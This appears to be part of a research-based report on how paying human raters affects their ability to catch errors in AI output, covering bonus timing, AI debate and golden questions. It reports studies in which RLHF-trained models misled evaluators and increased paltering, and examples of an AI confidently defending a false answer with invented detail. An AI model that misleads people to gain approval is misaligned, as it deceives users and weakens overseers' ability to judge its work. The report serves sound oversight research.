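The evaluators had money at stake on every answer. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one. Programmers earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong at full confidence, $4 if right and $2 if wrong at 75% confidence, and $2 if they said they were unsure. Even a programmer who had no idea did best to claim certainty, since a random guess at full confidence paid $5 on average, compared with $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage evaluators from staying undecided, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings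 as real probabilities.

Every evaluator worked under these terms, so this experiment can't show what the bonus did either. It does show a limit to what a bonus can do, because a larger one would not have given readers more time. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), too much to read carefully in three minutes, and readers used all of that time with both versions of the model. The programmers made more mistakes on programs from the trained model, even though they spent slightly longer on them.

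### Doubts about the training result

The claim that ordinary training made the models misleading is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and argued that major bugs may explain much of the result. The bugs made the training unrealistic and made it unusually easy for a model to earn rewards without doing the task. When they corrected one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They do accept that optimising for human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

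The bugs don't change what the evaluators did. People who earned more for being right accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. It is still uncertain whether a sound training process would produce models that have this effect.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025), which compared a model before and after RLHF, also supports the broader worry. RLHF raised the share of answers with the top satisfaction rating to more than 80%, but it also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading with true statements). The increases were large in a test set in an online marketplace and smaller, about 4 to 10%, in a test on politics.

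One possible remedy is to ask for approval later. *RLHS* (2025) trained a model on feedback given after a simulation of the outcome of the user's choice, and tested the approach with 200 people choosing products. The model trained on immediate approval scored marginally higher on immediate satisfaction, so a developer who collected only first impressions would have preferred it, even if buyers later regretted their purchases.

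### Does an opposing argument help?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope each system will expose errors in the other's argument that the judge might miss alone. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer that is right about half the time.

Early results for debate were promising. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) tested human judges on questions about a text they could not see. According to the survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), they answered with 88% accuracy after reading a debate, compared with 60% unaided. In the same study, AI judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a lone adviser was, because the extra skill helped wrong advice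 more than right advice. However, the debaters could consult the text, which gave them facts that the judges lacked.

Two newer studies used questions people already had opinions about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, such as that homemade masks block less than surgical ones, before and after questioning either one AI adviser or two AI debaters.

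The debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) were about little-known developments in science and technology. In one, Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both the true answer, that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and a false one, that it merely funded research and gave up. Each judge took part only once, so none could improve with practice.

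The table shows how often judges chose the false side.

| Study and format | Judgements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, one adviser | 448 | 39% | 40% |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 448 | 37% | 30% |
| Carro and colleagues, one adviser | 80 | 49% | 51% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 92 | 59% | 42% |

The averages for a single adviser obscure large effects in opposite directions. When the adviser in the COVID-19 study argued for the false side, judges chose that side in about 63% of sessions, up from 39% before the conversation. Only about 16% still chose the false side when the adviser argued for the true one. A lone adviser was very persuasive whichever side it took, much like Claude in the quiz.

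Both comparisons are confounded. In the COVID-19 study, all the judges first worked with a single adviser. The researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and reasoned well. This selection and the debate judges' extra practice could explain some of the difference.

The science study avoided this problem but was small. After a debate, nineteen people switched from the false side to the true one and only four did the reverse, which is good evidence that debate corrected more errors than it caused. However, these judges happened to start below chance, so they had more room to improve. They ended at 57.6% correct. In a sample of 92, that is not clearly better than guessing or than the 48.8% scored by judges who had one adviser. Two other groups read debates before discussing them. Their accuracy also rose after reading, from 52% to 63% and from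 50% to 54%, but neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests.

Talking with a single adviser also made people overconfident. In the science study, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% after the conversation, while accuracy fell slightly.

Judges in both studies were paid, but apparently received no bonus for accuracy. Carro and colleagues paid an average of £16.93 an hour for judging a debate and £11.48 for questioning one adviser. They gave some participants bonuses to encourage punctual attendance at group sessions, but don't specify the conditions further. Rahman and colleagues report a rate of about $16 an hour for the screening survey, and they mention no accuracy bonus in their account of these costs. Debate may therefore help people who have no direct financial reason to be right. Neither study varied the pay, so it is unknown whether debate would help more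 with a bonus.

An opposing argument can also do harm when the AI is usually right, because it gives people a reason to reject a correct answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told evaluators that a model was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, showing arguments for both answers improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but none of the methods they tested had an advantage overall. In the debate studies, one side was always false, so the opponent always had an error to expose.

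### Reasons without a label

In the crime reports, the speaker's voice marked every false statement, so a listener with a bonus could succeed by ignoring one speaker. Quiz takers couldn't do this, because Claude argued for right and wrong answers in the same confident style. If they had ignored Claude completely, they would have lost its help on about half of the questions.

The crime reports also gave no reasons to believe the false statements, whereas Claude backed its claim about Darwin's ship by naming a rival ship, explaining the supposed confusion and citing a memory of learning about it. If a bonus makes a quiz taker think harder about this false evidence, the extra thought may not help unless they know something about Darwin. Debate comes closer to supplying the missing label, since the opponent points out which claims are false. But the dishonest debater also calls the true claims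 false, so the judge still has to decide which debater to believe.

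## When and how should raters of AI output be paid?

Raters should hear about a bonus before they read the first answer, because telling them early adds no expense and may help. No experiment seems to have tested whether this timing matters when people rate AI output, and it probably matters less than in the crime-report task. The criteria for earning the bonus and how easily raters can find errors are likely to matter more than the timing.

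### Does the timing result carry over to raters?

In the crime-report task, a bonus reduced truth bias only when listeners knew about it beforehand. If people guard against false statements only while taking them in, raters should know what is at stake before they read an AI's answer. If so, a company that announces a bonus only at a later audit, and lets raters revise their earlier ratings, should see little improvement. The payment itself can come later, because raters who know from the start that an auditor will score some of their work next month have a stake while they read.

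The argument holds only if careful raters have something to notice, like the unreliable speaker's voice in the crime reports. AI answers usually contain no such cue, so a rater who knows about the money may read more carefully and still find nothing wrong.

Unlike the listeners, raters can usually reread an answer and look up its claims, so a late bonus may still help. This is inferred from the differences between the tasks, and it could be wrong, because people who have already accepted an answer may look mainly for evidence that supports it. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people became more confident in an AI model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

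Most raters judge many answers, so a bonus announced too late for one batch still comes before the next. Raters also learn over time how often the AI errs. If they find one mistake in a hundred answers, they may stop looking for mistakes, regardless of when they heard about the bonus.

Bonuses are common in research on people working with AI. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a review of 97 papers, found that 88 described some part of their payment scheme and 47 of those mentioned both base pay and a bonus. It would have been easy to vary when the bonus was announced, but no known experiment has done so. One could still exist in so large a literature.

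The closest evidence comes from the first study by Recchia and colleagues, which varied whether people knew about a bonus. Its 192 participants questioned an AI model about four hard problems in law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could earn an extra £6, but only half of them knew. Knowing had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how far they followed the model. But the researchers would pay the bonus only if an AI became at least 10 percentage points more accurate by imitating the participant's way of asking questions, and nobody earned it. The result therefore provides little evidence about bonuses for correct ratings and none about announcing a bonus late.

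### When is checking worth a rater's time?

A simple model gives a sense of how large a bonus would have to be. Suppose that raters who don't check an answer approve it. Checking then changes the rating only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals the error, so it pays if

b × q × r > c

Here b is the bonus per correct rating, q is the chance that the answer is wrong, r is the chance that checking reveals the error, and c is the cost of the rater's time. Suppose one answer in ten is wrong and a 30-second check reveals 60% of errors. At $15 an hour, 30 seconds cost 12.5 cents, so the bonus must exceed 0.125 ÷ (0.1 × 0.6), or about $2.08. The table shows how changes to this example affect the result.

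| Situation | Bonus needed per correct rating |
|---|---|
| Original example | $2.08 |
| Planted errors raise the share of wrong answers to three in ten | $0.69 |
| The same, but only planted errors can earn the bonus | $0.94 |
| Each wrong rating costs as much as a correct one earns | $1.04 |
| Reporting an error takes another minute | $2.33 |
| The answer key approves a fifth of the wrong answers | $3.47 |
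| A check takes four minutes | $16.67 |

The $0.69 bonus assumes that the company can score every rating, but a company that could do so would hardly need raters. To raise the share of wrong answers from one in ten to three in ten, about 22% of all items must be planted errors. If those are the only wrong answers that the company can score, the bonus has to be $0.94. Planting errors also makes raters more suspicious, which may lead them to reject more correct answers.

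The 30-second figure is optimistic for factual claims. In the experiments by Jain and colleagues, raters judged between 13 and 25 sentences an hour, or about one every 2.5 to 4.5 minutes. They spent some of that time reading, but a proper check clearly took most raters more than 30 seconds.

Even a $2.08 bonus would be a poor use of money. A rater who checked everything would be right about 96% of the time and earn an average of $2.00 per answer, for checks that cost 12.5 cents each. Most of the bonus money would reward approvals the rater would have given anyway. Paying $2.08 only for each confirmed error gives raters the same reason to check and costs an average of 12.5 cents per answer. But they could then earn more by rejecting everything unread, so the company would have to charge them at least 23 cents for each correct answer they rejected.

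The model leaves out several factors. Many raters check without a bonus because they care about getting things right or fear losing the work. For raters paid by the hour, checking takes effort but doesn't reduce their pay. Checking can also mislead a rater into rejecting a correct answer. Most importantly, raters act on what they believe about q. Someone who finds an answer convincing will think it unlikely to be wrong and see little point in checking it. Truth bias therefore weakens the incentive to check convincing answers, where that incentive is most needed.

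The effort required to report an error may matter more in practice than the extra 25 cents in the table. Beck and colleagues required some participants to supply the right figure whenever they flagged a wrong one, and these participants caught fewer errors than those who only had to flag them. A company that wants corrections should probably pay for them separately or ask someone else to write them.

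### What if the answer key is wrong?

A bonus for correct ratings rewards agreement with the company's answer key. Suppose the key wrongly lists a share k of the false answers as correct. A rater who catches one of these loses the bonus that a careless approval would have earned. The gain from checking falls from b × q × r to b × q × r × (1 − 2k), if the rater is as likely to catch these errors as any others. When k is a fifth, the required bonus rises to $3.47. When k is a half, no bonus makes checking worthwhile, and above that, raters earn less by checking than by approving carelessly.

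Jain and colleagues used the majority verdict of three specially trained raters as their answer key, and found it very accurate when they checked some of the verdicts themselves. A key from ordinary raters is riskier, especially if they have all read the same persuasive answer. Beck and colleagues point out that agreement between people who saw the same AI suggestion can make their work look better than it is. Rewarding agreement would then teach raters to accept what other raters find convincing.

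### Test items, prizes, penalties and feedback

Companies can test raters by mixing in "golden questions", items whose answers the company already knows. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that these questions must have a clear right answer and look like the rest of the work. They recommend using a few tens to a hundred, because raters can more easily game a small set.

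In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, those who got all the hidden test items right were more accurate on the other items than those who missed at least one. This difference was larger than the one between raters who passed and failed obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Because all the raters could earn a bonus, the experiment shows that test items can identify careful raters, but it doesn't show that paying for correct answers to them makes anyone more careful.

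Liu, Cai and colleagues choose as test items those on which a reward model, which predicts human preferences, is most certain. This should work well for catching inattentive raters, but less well for catching raters who are fooled by persuasive errors. Because the model learned from human preferences, it may miss the same errors people do, so the test could leave out the most convincing falsehoods or even count them as correct. A safer method would be to change one fact in a verified answer, so that the company knows the error but the rater still has to find it.

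*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking whether raters are consistent with themselves on matters of taste, where they can reasonably disagree with each other. That would not help with persuasive errors, because a rater who believes the same falsehood twice is still consistent.

A prize for passing a threshold motivates some raters much more than others. Suppose raters win $15 for getting at least 12 of 14 ratings right. Getting one rating right affects whether a rater wins only if exactly 11 of the other 13 are right. The table shows the chance of that multiplied by the prize.

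| Rater's usual accuracy | Value of getting one more rating right |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0.14 |
| 67% | $1.56 |
| 80% | $4.02 |
| 99% | $0.10 |

Raters near the passing threshold have a strong reason to try harder, while the weakest and the best have almost none. Raters who can already pass may also ease off until they are just above the threshold. Liu, Cai and colleagues show that, because of this, adding test items improves the company's control much more slowly than you would expect from ordinary statistics.

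Paying raters for reaching a threshold may still work. Recchia and colleagues cite a review from 2000 in which payment for reaching a set standard was effective across various tasks. A prize for the top 10% has a weakness similar to that of a threshold, and raters also can't know what score they need. Paying for each scored rating avoids both problems.

Penalties can make raters admit doubt. If a correct rating earns b, a wrong one costs p and "unsure" earns nothing, it pays to answer only when the chance of being right exceeds p ÷ (b + p). In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, the gain and the loss were both 10 cents, so the break-even point was 50%. A penalty three times the reward would raise it to 75%. The company could then send the unsure cases to an expert. But this works only if raters know roughly how reliable they are, and in one of those experiments, people who had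 access to the AI's bad advice were far too confident. Penalties would also hurt careful raters most when the answer key is wrong.

Ho and others, cited by Holstein and colleagues, found that performance pay improved the quality of online workers' output only on tasks where extra effort helped. Beck and colleagues call the evidence on such pay mixed, and note that higher fixed pay has not consistently improved quality either. In a pilot for *ChatBench* (2025), average accuracy was higher with a bonus of 10 cents per correct answer in 19 of 27 comparisons on maths questions. This is mildly encouraging, but the comparisons overlapped and the gains were small.

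Feedback could help by showing raters how often the AI is wrong and what its errors look like. It should cover correct approvals as well as missed errors, or raters may conclude that nearly everything is wrong. The evidence that feedback helps raters is indirect, since Shaw and Nave's experiment combined it with money. Practice may help too. In the work by Jain and colleagues, unassisted raters' accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in the last, although weaker raters may have dropped out in between.

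Companies could also spend the money on more raters. In the first of those rounds, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, while the majority verdict of about five or six raters was right 80.6% of the time. The same team's bonus had no significant effect on overall accuracy. But extra raters cost several times as much, and a majority vote corrects only mistakes that most raters don't make, so if an AI's argument misleads four raters out of five, the verdict will still be wrong.

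### Asking for the rater's own answer first

Raters can also commit to an answer of their own before they see the AI's. This makes them think about the question before the AI can influence them, which an early bonus is also supposed to do.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested the idea with photographs of meals. The 199 people in their analysis had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it, with help from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Some saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to either answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

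When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion at once picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% with the three obstacles and 49% without any AI. So the obstacles prevented less than half of the loss of accuracy caused by wrong suggestions. They did not improve overall accuracy (57%, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestion at once), which implies that people also made less use of the AI when it was right. The effects of the three obstacles did not differ significantly, so it is unclear whether answering first is better than a short wait.

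Professionals showed a similar pattern. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own diagnosis first agreed less with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds. They took no longer but found the AI less useful. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so this independence had a drawback. The comparison is only suggestive because there were so few participants, and earlier tests cited in the paper had mixed results.

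Across ten datasets, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also found that people who answered first tended to keep their answer whether or not the AI was right. It worked better to collect the human and AI judgements separately and have another person settle disagreements independently. The gain came mainly from cases where the AI was right. This method also suits rating persuasive answers, because the person who settles the disagreement need not read the AI's argument.

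But people don't always stick to their first answers. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, everyone answered before talking to the AI model, yet their confidence still moved towards the model's initial answer, on average, even when it was wrong. Their own first answers had been only slightly better than chance. People probably see no reason to defend an answer that is little more than a guess, just as judging trivia on first sight protected people only when they knew the facts.

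The obstacles also don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three such obstacles failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice about the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. It also notes that nobody seems to have tested them against an AI that manipulates people over a long conversation, which would be the closest match to a persuasive chatbot.

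Having raters answer before seeing the AI's answer could make bonuses cheaper. In the model by Holstein and colleagues, a bonus paid only for correct independent answers should equal the cost of the effort divided by the rater's chance of being right. If 30 seconds of effort costs 12.5 cents and the rater has a 70% chance of being right, the bonus is about 18 cents. Working out an answer will often take longer, but even at two minutes the bonus would be only about 71 cents. Answering first would also stop raters from collecting the bonus by copying the AI's answer, unless they consulted another AI.

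### An experiment that could settle the timing question

A direct test would vary three things: whether raters learn of a bonus before reading, after reading or never; whether a visible mark identifies the errors; and whether raters can reread the answers. That makes 12 groups. The researchers could take verified AI answers and change one fact in half of them, so that they know for certain which answers contain an error. Everyone would read a set of answers and then rate them. Raters in the "after reading" groups would learn of the bonus just before rating, as in the crime-report task.

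Each person should rate only one set, because the late group would know about the money before starting a second. The researchers should pay the bonus for each correct rating and give feedback only at the end. They would need to count accepted errors and rejected correct answers separately, to tell better judgement from general suspicion. They should also record who reopened an answer and for how long.

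| | No rereading | Rereading allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Marked errors | An early bonus should help and a late one should not, as in 2024 | A late bonus should help if people had only lost the label, but not if the false content has already shaped their judgement |
| Unmarked errors | Neither bonus should help much, except where raters know the subject | Both should help if raters can find the errors on a second look; only the early one should help if the first reading settles what they believe |

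The condition with unmarked errors and rereading is closest to ordinary rating work. If bonuses announced early and late worked equally well there, companies could stop worrying about when to announce them.

The experiment would need about 230 people in each group, or 2,800 in all, to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups. Testing whether rereading changes the effect of a late bonus would take twice as many, because it means comparing two differences. A cheaper first step would leave out the marked errors and use six groups of about 470. It would still need the early-bonus groups so that, if a late bonus failed, researchers could tell whether any bonus could have worked on the same answers.
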